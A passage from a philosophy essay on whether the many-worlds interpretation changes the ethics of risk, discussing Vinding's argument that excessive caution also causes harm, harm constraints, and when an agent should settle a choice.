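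The number of branches is probably not well defined, so it is better to read this as advice to minimize the total weight of the branches in which we injure people. Even then, Magnus Vinding argues in *Why the Many-Worlds Interpretation May Not Have Significant Ethical Implications*, caution can also harm people. For example, an ambulance driver who chooses the slower of two speeds is less likely to hit someone but more likely to reach the patient too late.

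| | Normal speed | Extreme caution |
|---|---|---|
| Weight in which a pedestrian dies | 0.000001 | 0.0000001 |
| Weight in which the patient dies | 0.05 | 0.06 |

On average, driving with extreme caution saves about a millionth of a pedestrian and loses a hundredth of a patient. By Vinding's standard of expected suffering, the normal speed is better whether there is one world or many. He accepts that we may need to be more careful than we are, but he doesn't think many-worlds is the reason. A large enough ordinary universe would also contain people like us who suffer every unlikely accident, and few people think this should change how they drive.

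Vinding's reply is convincing for anyone who counts all suffering equally, but a harm constraint distinguishes between causing a death, as the driver would, and failing to prevent one, as when a patient dies of illness. A constrained agent can still drive at normal speed if its rule tolerates a one-in-a-million risk, as any workable rule must. Caution can also cause harm directly. Someone who drives very slowly on a motorway may make other drivers crash, and would then fail by Pearce's own standard.

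Pearce's observation about unlikely disasters is valuable even without assuming many-worlds. People who round a one-in-a-million risk down to zero will take too many such risks, and thinking of the victims as real may help them correct this. But treating the same risk as a certainty would be an overcorrection.

### When to settle a choice

If an agent knows which option is harmful, settling the choice against it is clearly better than randomizing, because any weight given to the harmful option adds expected harm without preventing harm in other branches.

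As with the government's two policies, the any-branch rule favours a settled choice even when the agent doesn't know which option is harmful. But settling the choice helps only an idealized agent like Helen, and only when nothing in her surroundings can turn a harmless choice into a harmful one. An ordinary person will break the any-branch rule whether or not their choice is settled.
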